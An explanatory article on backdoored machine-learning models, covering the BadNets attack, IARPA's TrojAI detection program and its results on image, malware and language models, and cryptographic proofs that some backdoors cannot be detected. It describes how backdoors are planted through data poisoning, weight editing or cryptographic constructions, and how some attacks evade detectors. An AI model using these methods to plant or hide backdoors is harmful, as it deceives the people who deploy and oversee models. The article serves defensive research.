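# Can trojaned AI models be detected? The IARPA TrojAI program and the proof of undetectable backdoors

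## What a trojaned model is and what detecting one means

A trojaned model is a machine-learning model that contains a backdoor, or trojan. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model, and it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Two bodies of work address whether a user can discover a backdoor by examining the finished model. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a program named TrojAI in which research teams built detectors and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on thousands of models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are some backdoors no efficient test can detect.

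The usual example is a classifier that identifies traffic signs for a car. It distinguishes stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs about as well as any comparable network, but labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when there is a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built this classifier for *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on image recognition. On unmarked signs, the trojaned network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. It labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

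An ordinary accuracy test misses this because the buyer counts the classifier's errors on labelled photographs of signs as they normally look, and the attacker wants the model to work correctly on those. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because it would still contain no stop signs with yellow squares. A gap of 0.7 percentage points does not reveal the backdoor either when the buyer has no equivalent model without one for comparison. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, the trojaned networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 points above that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes below it. To catch the backdoor by testing, the buyer would have to guess the trigger, and the attacker can choose any shape, colour and position.

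### How a backdoor gets in

Most attacks in the research literature poison the training data. Gu and colleagues copied photographs from the training set, pasted the yellow square on the stop sign in each copy, changed the copy's label to "speed limit" and trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers fit the labels. To fit all of these labels, the network has to learn both to recognize the signs and to make an exception when the trigger is present. In one of the sign networks, the team found neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

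An attacker can poison a model by altering a tiny part of its training data. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary who adds just a few mislabelled stop signs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, cites attacks that succeeded after poisoning 0.005% of the data. A careful attacker also trains the model to avoid side effects. TrojAI's model builders put triggers on signs of other classes as well but labelled those signs correctly, so that the model learned to react to the trigger only on stop signs.

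An attacker who has a model's trained weights can insert a trojan by editing them directly, without poisoning the training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) with four network architectures and four datasets, and their triggers worked more than 96% of the time. They argue that editing gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning does, and they used that freedom to evade many existing defences. For language models, Reese and colleagues describe an editing method, BadEdit, that needs only 15 clean text samples and their poisoned counterparts. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) considers an attacker with even less expertise, who gives a general-purpose language model the weights and a plain-language instruction and has it write the edit without running the target model.

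The remaining route is the architecture, the plan of the network's layers and connections. Gu and colleagues illustrate it with a second, small network that runs beside the normal sign classifier and detects only the yellow square. When it detects the square, a final layer overrides the classifier's output. In their scenario the buyer chooses the architecture, so the attacker has to encode the extra network in the weights, but an attacker who supplies the architecture can add it directly. An architectural backdoor is hard to remove. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) retrained trojaned models from scratch on a different dataset. This removed the backdoors in the weights, but the architectural one still cut accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever the trigger appeared.

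TrojAI nevertheless left architectural backdoors out of its tests, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the network's definition with the published design and ask about any deviation. That argument is reasonable for a standard design but weaker for a novel one. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, warns that automated design tools produce networks so intricate that a malicious branch is hard to spot. A backdoor in the weights adds no such branch to the network, whatever its design.

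### What the buyer has to work with

Suppose a carmaker gets the sign classifier from a vendor or a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download trained models. The carmaker has the model's architecture and weights, can run it as often as it likes, and probably has some photographs of signs. It does not have the training data and did not observe the training. TrojAI started from this situation because, according to Reese and colleagues, many organisations now get their models from outside suppliers.

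Retraining a trojaned model for a new task does not reliably remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network that recognised US traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. For a network retrained from a US model without a trojan, the same trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

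A detector here is a program that takes the finished model and returns the probability that it is trojaned. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) calls this model-level detection and notes that the detector may use clean examples but is never given an input with the trigger. Defences at other stages need different material. For example, a filter for training data would search the photographs for stop signs with the wrong label, but the carmaker does not have those photographs.

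A run-time monitor checks each input as it arrives. *SpecGuard* (2026), for instance, monitors a large language model paired with a small "draft" model that predicts the large model's next words. If the large model rejects unusually many of these predictions, the query is suspect. Short harmless answers can also produce many rejections, and the method fails if the draft model has learned the same backdoor. Even a perfect monitor could detect the backdoor only when somebody used the trigger, which in the carmaker's case would be when the car was at the junction.

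A learned backdoor also differs from malicious code in a model file. Some file formats, including Python's pickle format, can carry instructions that the computer executes while loading the file. Such code can steal passwords or install software before the model classifies any signs, and a scanner can look for it much as antivirus software does. The yellow-square backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so it contains no instructions for a scanner to find, and it acts only when the model processes a marked sign. Converting the file to a format that stores only numbers removes the malicious code but leaves the backdoor intact.

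### How to score a detector

Attack success rate measures the backdoor. It is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. Other measures apply to the detector, which returns a probability that a model is trojaned. Its user has to pick a threshold above which to reject the model. A clean model scoring above the threshold is a false positive, and a trojaned model scoring below it is a miss.

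This example uses four sign classifiers, two trojaned and two clean, and two imaginary detectors, one cautious and one bold. The penalties come from cross-entropy, which is explained below.

| Model | Truth | Cautious score | Penalty | Bold score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | trojaned | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.9995 | 0.00 |
| B | trojaned | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| C | clean | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.999 | 6.91 |
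| D | clean | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Mean | | | 0.51 | | 1.91 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the cautious detector catches A and B but also rejects C, a false positive. Raising the threshold to 0.8 clears C but misses B. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In this example, A scores higher than both C and D, while B scores higher than D but lower than C. The trojaned model scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

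Cross-entropy scores the probabilities themselves. If a detector gives a model the score *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The cross-entropy is the mean penalty, so lower is better. A detector that gives every model 0.5 gets ln 2, about 0.69, and the cautious detector does better, at 0.51. The bold detector ranks the four models in the same order and has the same ROC-AUC of 0.75, but its cross-entropy is 1.91, nearly three times that of always giving 0.5. Almost all of that comes from its near-certain score for C. A score of exactly 1 for a clean model would make the penalty infinite.

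Teams in TrojAI soon learned to clip their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and the program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure so that they would spend less effort on calibration. ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones, which suits a contest, but the carmaker has only one model to judge and needs a threshold that holds for models of unknown origin. Such thresholds can be fragile. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flagged two of six clean models that were unusual only because training had changed their weights in smaller steps. Rescaling the measurements removed both false positives, but the researchers discovered the problem only by testing clean models from a different training recipe.

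### Where the definition blurs

Some false positives are harder to dismiss as mistakes, because clean models can fail in much the same way as trojaned ones. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, and it works on models that nobody has tampered with. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white stickers that made an ordinary classifier label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". The stickers worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The effect looks the same as that of the yellow square in BadNets, but the BadNets attacker trained a network to respond to a chosen sticker, while Eykholt and colleagues searched for stickers that fooled an existing network. A detector that looks for patterns that make a model classify stop signs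 as speed-limit signs could find either kind.

Checking whether a pattern works on many inputs seems to be an unreliable way to tell a trojan's trigger from an adversarial example. Many adversarial examples fit only a single image, but normally trained models can also be fooled by one pattern across many inputs. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 such models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier give the same wrong answer on 93.82% of a 50,000-image test set. In a model that judges film reviews, the word "tomatoes" flipped the verdict on 90% of the test samples.

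Some of these weaknesses are shortcuts that a model learns from honest data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a standard image classifier label it "tennis ball". The paper also describes a backdoor planted by pasting hats onto correctly labelled training pictures of cats, which made the model more likely to label another object "cat" if it had a hat on. The data alone doesn't show that the hat is an attack and the tennis ball an accident. The paper concludes that detection without assumptions is "ill-defined", and proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. It argues that if another feature were stronger, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This approach is sensible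 for someone who has the training set, but the carmaker doesn't have it.

Language models have the same difficulty. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried about 24,000 random words and word fragments as candidate triggers on models with known backdoors. On one trojaned safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the output from "unsafe" to "safe", so a high success rate could not identify the planted trigger. A further measurement, of how each candidate changes the link between the input and the model's weights, removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones.

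A model is trojaned only if somebody planted the behaviour, but a detector has only the resulting weights to examine. The carmaker may not care much whether the behaviour was planted. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones, and a sticker that sends a car through a stop sign is worth knowing about whoever is to blame. The distinction matters in a benchmark because the labels record which models had a backdoor planted in them, so a detector loses points for finding a real weakness in a clean model.

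## What the TrojAI program tested and found

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to cover more kinds of models and to work on removing backdoors as well as detecting them. The last test rounds date from late 2024. Four groups of companies and universities built detectors under contract, and outside teams could also enter. NIST and its partners made the test models and scored the detectors.

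### How the tests worked

Each round covered one task, such as classifying traffic signs or answering questions about a text. NIST trained a set of models for the task, planted backdoors in about half of them and split the set into three parts. Teams developed their detectors on the first part, which was labeled to show which models had backdoors. NIST used the second for the official test and held back the third to check whether repeated submissions had merely tuned a detector to the test models.

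The teams never saw the models in the official test. Each team packed its detector and the software it needed into one file and sent it to NIST, which ran it on machines without an internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that if researchers had been given the test models, they could have stepped in by hand or spotted a trojan by looking at a model's inputs and outputs. The program's goal was to develop detectors that worked without such help. According to IARPA, the testers analysed the submissions after each round to learn under what conditions the detectors worked.

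NIST built 19,264 models in all. The smallest were malware classifiers with a few layers that took 135 measurements of a PDF file, such as its page count, as input. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Coloured polygons triggered some of the image backdoors, and filters that tinted the whole picture triggered others. One object detector missed the only zebra with a patch on it but found all the others. A game-playing agent that normally avoided lava walked into it when lava squares appeared in the shape of a cross.

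A detector beat an early round if its cross-entropy fell below 0.345, half the loss from giving every model a 50% chance of being trojaned. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 71% for every model would just reach that threshold. The best submission in each of the first eleven rounds, which NIST numbered 0 to 10, beat it, with losses between 0.160 and 0.324.

### Weight analysis

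Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and weight analysis looks for signs of that change without running the model. If an image classifier has a trigger that works on pictures of every class, it has to assign any picture that contains the trigger to the attacker's target class, along with the pictures that belong there. The team from the University of California San Diego found that this tends to leave unusually large positive weights in the part of the last layer that computes the target class's score. A simple detector can add up the last-layer weights for each class and test whether one total is an outlier.

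Most backdoors in TrojAI worked on fewer classes or left fainter signs, so the teams let a classifier learn what to look for. The group at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) went about it like this:

1. For every layer of a model, compute summary statistics of the weights, such as the smallest, the largest, the mean and the spread. Add the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions.
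2. Do the same for many models that are known to be trojaned or clean.
3. Train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to separate the two groups by these statistics.
4. Compute the statistics of an unknown model and let the classifier return the probability that it is trojaned.

ICSI's detector completed the whole PDF malware round in only about ten minutes. It needs no sample inputs, but it does require a collection of labelled models similar to the one under test.

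Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not what the network computes. The means and singular values of the weights also stay the same, but raw weights may not line up from one model to the next. One TrojAI method that used raw weights therefore sorted them by size. On digit classifiers from a separate contest, which had been trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one type of image model in TrojAI's September 2022 round, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. Those models had started from public, already trained ones, so their neurons were probably still in matching order, and sorting discarded that information.

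Starting from a public model also helps the detector. A defender who has the original can subtract its weights to isolate what the later training changed, and a backdoor is easier to find in that difference. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made detection significantly easier. NIST trained models from scratch where it had the resources to, but it could not do so for language models or its later object detectors. High scores on those models therefore apply best to a buyer who knows which model the vendor started from and has a clean copy of it.

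### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion attempts to reconstruct the trigger by running the model. For the sign classifier with the yellow square, a detector could start with a few clean photographs of stop signs and lay a faint random patch over each. It computes how to change each pixel of the patch to make "speed limit" a more likely answer, adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. A penalty on the patch's size keeps it from covering the whole sign. The search yields either a small patch that makes the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs or nothing useful. The detector repeats the search for other pairs of classes, and if one pair needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model is probably trojaned.

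The search is slow because the classes the attacker chose are unknown. Purdue University's K-Arm method cut the scanning time by 62% to 99% by focusing mostly on classes where the patch was shrinking quickly. It still checked the others occasionally, because the real target can look unpromising at first. In one TrojAI model, the patch for the true target class stayed larger than many others until the fifth pass.

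Object detectors take even longer to scan because they examine many regions of each picture at once. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model on average, but NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds, partly by concentrating on the most promising regions and searching only for polygon-shaped patches. The team justified this restriction by arguing that attackers of object detectors need triggers they can attach to a physical object. That is reasonable, but NIST's triggers were also polygons, and a buyer would not know what shape an attacker had chosen.

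Text requires a different search from images, because a detector can't change a word by a small amount as it can a pixel. Purdue's PICCOLO method inserts a blend of every word in the vocabulary into a sentence, with a probability for each word. These probabilities can change gradually, so the same kind of search works on them. The words that end up with high probabilities are candidates for the trigger, and PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

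The table gives the ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for ICSI's weight analysis and for the best team using trigger inversion. A dash means their two summaries list no result.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 (four rounds) | image classification | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| March 2021 to January 2022 (five rounds) | text | – | 0.92–0.95 |
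| August 2022 | object detection | – | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | image classification | – | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | PDF malware | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | object detection | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | lava game | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | question answering | 0.95 | – |
| August 2023 | lava game, random layout | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
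| April 2024 | language models | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as models grew, but it did not always score highest. In September 2022, the method that used raw weights scored 0.99, while the best listed inversion result was 0.86. Both methods scored 0.96 on the object detectors of August 2022, but the raw-weight method scored only 0.52 on those of February 2023, about the same as guessing. The Purdue team points out that the August round used two model designs and a single dataset, whereas the February round mixed several datasets and designs. A classifier trained on labelled models has an advantage only when the new models closely resemble them.

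### A perfect score on language models

Searching for a language model's trigger is much harder, because the trigger could be any phrase of any length. Purdue's BAIT method searches for the attacker's target output instead. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply "Click this link for more information" whenever a secret phrase appears. In training, the model also learns that each word of that reply follows from the words before it. If someone gives the model an ordinary prompt and starts the answer with "Click", the rest of the sentence becomes likely even without the secret phrase.

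BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and begins the answer to each with the same token. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over all the prompts, adds the most likely token to every answer and repeats. A planted sentence stays likely for all the prompts, whereas a clean model's continuation normally depends on the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point and flags the model if any sequence scores above 0.9. Because averages over a few prompts are imprecise, it follows several likely tokens at each step and drops sequences that look unpromising.

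In the Purdue team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five older search methods, which the team adapted to look for a trigger and its output together, averaged 0.61. In TrojAI's first language-model round, in April 2024, BAIT scored 1.00. When NIST revised the round, BAIT scored 1.00 again on its first attempt, without adjustment. A team from the research institute SRI International also scored 1.00, with a method that looks for text the model has memorised unusually well.

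Those scores come from a test set of only 12 models. If six of them were trojaned, a detector that generally misses a third of trojaned models would still have about a 9% chance of catching all six. All 12 also started from the same known model, Meta's Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. BAIT's results on other language models make luck an unlikely explanation, but the scores depended heavily on the choice of backdoor. NIST had trained the trojaned models to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed text, and they memorised both. Given only the word "mercury", for instance, a model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues say that this made the backdoors very easy to detect, and both winning methods rely on this kind of memorisation.

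NIST then designed a backdoor without a fixed output. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then went on to advertise a fictional product related to the question. The trojaned models also generated advertisements that were not in their training data. In the October 2024 round, which had 136 test models, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6 in ROC-AUC and above 1.0 in cross-entropy. A detector that always answered 0.5 would have had a lower cross-entropy. The new backdoor probably explains much of the drop, because the advertisement changes with every question and a method like BAIT has no single sentence to recover.

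This fits the program's conclusion that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but that conclusion is too broad for attacks with a fixed output. An attacker who wants a model to produce one particular malicious command still has to train it to produce that command, and BAIT found such commands in models that the Purdue team could access only through OpenAI's interface. The October result is a bigger problem for a buyer worried about less specific behaviour, such as subtly promoting a product or writing insecure code.

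### Where detectors failed

A good score in one round did not guarantee a good score in another, even when the task stayed the same. NIST tested detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. The detectors that ARM and its university partner built for the December models did well on those models and poorly on the others. Purdue and its partners got better at building detectors that worked across rounds, and some of their February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. NIST warns on its leaderboard that the losses apply only to the dataset in question and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

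SRI's detector for game-playing agents transferred much better. It measures how each part of the agent's view influences its next move. Nearby lava makes a clean agent much less likely to step forward, but this effect was missing in the trojaned agent that SRI examined. The detector scored 0.99 on one lava game and, without any tuning, 0.98 on another with a different layout and trigger. It may have transferred because it relies on how the agent responds to lava, which the attack has to change, rather than on what a particular trigger looks like.

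The average over a round can also hide backdoors that detectors mostly miss. For the text round of January 2022, NIST selected 25 detectors that had passed its quality thresholds. They judged about 84% of models correctly overall, but only 32% of the models that pick out names in a text and had a certain type of phrase as their trigger. An attacker who learned of this gap could use that type of trigger, and the overall average would then be of little help to a buyer.

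Detectors flagged clean models as trojaned throughout the program. In the sentiment round of April 2021, eight of the better detectors misjudged about 8% of clean models and 15% of trojaned ones. Results were much worse in the Windows malware round of August 2024, when no detector met NIST's usual thresholds. The five best misjudged about 72% of clean models and 17% of trojaned ones, so a rejection was weak evidence that a model was trojaned.

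Many false alarms came from mistakes that clean networks ordinarily make. If a clean network often confuses two signs, a search for a trigger can find a patch that causes the confusion. To limit this, NIST trained its models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples. The Purdue team found that false triggers were common without such training, as in the August 2020 round. Its Ex-Ray method compares a suspected trigger with the natural differences between the two classes. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping the nose will make a face recogniser mistake one for the other, so a patch that does the same is no proof of tampering. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%. Still, a buyer's models may not have had NIST's training, so detectors could raise more false alarms on them than in the later rounds.

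ICSI's weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, while a small one needs fewer, larger changes that stand out. Part of the decline may be due to too little training data, because larger models yield more statistics and the classifier then needs more labelled examples, which are expensive to make. NIST published 1,000 training models for the first image round in 2020 but only 12 for the first language-model round. Small models can still be hard to classify. The networks in the botnet round were fairly small, and both approaches scored barely above 0.7.

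The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detectors' methods, as a real attacker might. Researchers at Indiana University, who were part of TrojAI, designed an attack called GRASP to counter trigger inversion, which searches for a trigger by following gradual changes in the model's output. GRASP alters how the output changes near inputs with the trigger, so that the search fails to reach the trigger while the backdoor keeps working. A better search might still find such a backdoor. NIST planted its test backdoors by poisoning training data or changing the rewards in a game. It included no architectural backdoors, and none of its methods used cryptography, on which the 2022 proof relies.

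## The proof that some backdoors cannot be detected

In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir used cryptography to construct backdoors that no efficient detector can find. Their example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application that the classifier would reject approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor in BadNets instead relied on a fixed pattern, a yellow square placed on stop signs.

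### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's procedure, which returns a trojaned classifier and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers from the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable, meaning that every efficient test flags trojaned classifiers almost exactly as often as clean ones. Let *A* be a test that answers 1 for "trojaned", *h* a clean classifier and *h′* a trojaned one. For every efficient *A*, the difference

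|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h′*) = 1]|

must be negligible. It has to shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power as *n* grows, where *n* is a security parameter that works like the length of a cryptographic key. A test that flags 30% of the trojaned classifiers would then also flag about 30% of the clean ones, and no efficient detector could have a ROC-AUC noticeably above 0.5.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even tests that receive the architecture and all the weights cannot.

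The word "computationally" is needed because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible key. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, but the number of possible keys doubles with every added bit. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

The proofs also assume that the cryptography behind the backdoors is secure, which nobody has proved. The mildest such assumption is that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can reverse them. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Anyone who built an efficient detector for these backdoors could use it to break the cryptography.

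### A backdoor that checks signatures

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. The signer signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given signatures on many others.

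The attacker adds a component to a finished classifier. The component treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature. In a loan application, the least significant digits could hold the signature and the rest the message. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier and gives the answer the attacker encoded in the message. Otherwise, the original classifier decides.

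A tester who can only submit applications sees a difference only if one of them carries a valid signature. Finding such an application means forging a signature, which the assumption rules out. The construction works on any classifier, regardless of how it was trained, and requires only that one-way functions exist. Each signature is valid only for its own message, so a bank that caught a hundred doctored applications still could not produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

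An inspector who has the weights may well recognise the component that checks signatures, since the construction is not designed to hide it. For one signature scheme, the paper shows that the check fits into a four-layer network, which might look less conspicuous, but it could not prove that the check escapes notice. Even with the full description of the network, however, no efficient search can find an input on which the trojaned classifier and the original differ, so trigger inversion would fail to recover the trigger.

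### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights. For an input *x*, each unit in the hidden layer computes a feature

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)),

where *g* is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and *b* is a random offset. The product *g*·*x* multiplies each number in *g* by the matching number in *x* and adds up the results. The classifier then multiplies every feature by its trained output weight, adds them up and answers "approve" if the sum is positive and "reject" if it is negative.

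The attacker tampers only with the random draws. There is a secret list of numbers *s*, most of them zero, and the attacker draws every *g* so that *g*·*s* falls very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 2.5. Training then proceeds honestly on the prescribed data. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds *s* to an input. A whole number inside the brackets would turn the cosine through full circles and leave it unchanged, but the additional half reverses its sign:

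cos(2π(*g*·(*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)).

Adding *s* reverses the sign of every feature at once. If three features are 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 and their output weights are 2, 1 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.4 and the classifier approves the loan. With *s* added, the features become −0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, the sum is −1.4 and the classifier rejects it. The same shift turns a rejection into an approval. The proof assumes that the original sum is not extremely close to zero, because small rounding errors could then prevent the reversal.

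The attacker's draws lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of *s*, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". To an inspector who does not know this direction, they look like ordinary draws from a bell curve, and a space with thousands of dimensions has far too many directions to try. Distinguishing the layered draws from ordinary ones is a version of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that this problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that even quantum computers cannot find these vectors efficiently, and much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on this assumption.

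The proof for the whole classifier is short. If someone had an efficient detector for these backdoors and received a batch of draws of unknown origin, they could train a classifier on top of the draws in the normal way and run the detector on it. A verdict of "trojaned" would indicate that the draws were layered, so the detector would solve a problem that is assumed to have no efficient solution. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the inspector also has the training data. A proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data would rule out the backdoor only if it also covered the random numbers.

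Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get *s*, and then use it on any application. In practice, developers usually go on to train the randomly initialised layers too. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the backdoor survives this, so they describe the construction as a proof of concept.

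The second white-box construction uses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. The first layer is again random, and the network outputs "yes" if the average of the units exceeds a threshold. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average above the threshold, so the backdoor can turn "no" into "yes" but not the reverse. Detecting the backdoor would mean solving the sparse PCA problem, the problem of finding such a direction when most of its entries are zero. The presumed difficulty of this problem is based on the planted clique conjecture, which states that no efficient algorithm can detect a modest group of fully connected points hidden in a large random graph.

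### Why a robustness test cannot settle the matter

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors can prevent efficient tests from certifying that a classifier resists adversarial examples. Suppose a future training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, and an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for that method. The trojaned classifier would have an adversarial example close to every input, but no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. Any efficient test that certified the robust classifiers would therefore certify the trojaned ones about as often. For testers who can only submit inputs, the signature construction provides such a backdoor for every training method. For testers with the weights, the conclusion applies only to methods for which someone has constructed a white-box undetectable backdoor.

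The undetectability proof for random Fourier features holds, but the example is weak because the key gives the attacker little special power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* argues that the backdoor needs much smaller changes to the input than natural adversarial examples do. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker can with it. Since clean and trojaned models of this type are indistinguishable, the same search should succeed on clean ones too, so the clean models were not robust in the first place.

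### How far the proofs reach

Both white-box constructions depend on a layer of random weights that training never changes, whereas training a language model normally changes the weights in every layer. Proving that trojaned weights look like clean ones requires an exact description of clean ones, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that no such description is known for trained models. That paper extends the white-box result to already trained image classifiers, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) objects that the proof compares the trojaned classifier with a noisy version of the clean one instead of the original.

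*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks of any depth by changing the definition of an honest model. In this setup, an honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its workings are unreadable but its answers stay the same. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

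The attacker adds a backdoor before the program is obfuscated. The backdoor contains a long number computed from a short secret, and it activates only when an input contains a secret that produces the same number. If the number were instead truly random and of the same length, almost certainly no secret would produce it, so the backdoor would never activate and the program would always give the same answers as the clean one. After obfuscation, no efficient test could tell the program with the random number from the clean one. No efficient test can tell the computed number from a random one either, so none can tell the trojaned program from the clean one. A signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

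This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, and it applies only where honest developers also obfuscate their models. An obfuscated model would probably attract attention among ordinary ones. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have a reason to obfuscate, because it protects trade secrets and training data. But they call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical. The version for language models also assumes a way to hide a code in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, such as a pattern of spelling mistakes.

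Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for deep networks that requires no obfuscation. The first layer must be random, fixed and much narrower than the input, the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. If the first layer reduces *n* numbers to *m*, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*) in telling backdoored networks from clean ones, ignoring slowly growing factors. Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one lets the attacker change an input substantially while barely affecting the output, which could help a forbidden item pass for a permitted one. Clean networks of this type also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, which is why unlimited computing power helps the tester so little, but no efficient algorithm can find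 these pairs without the key.

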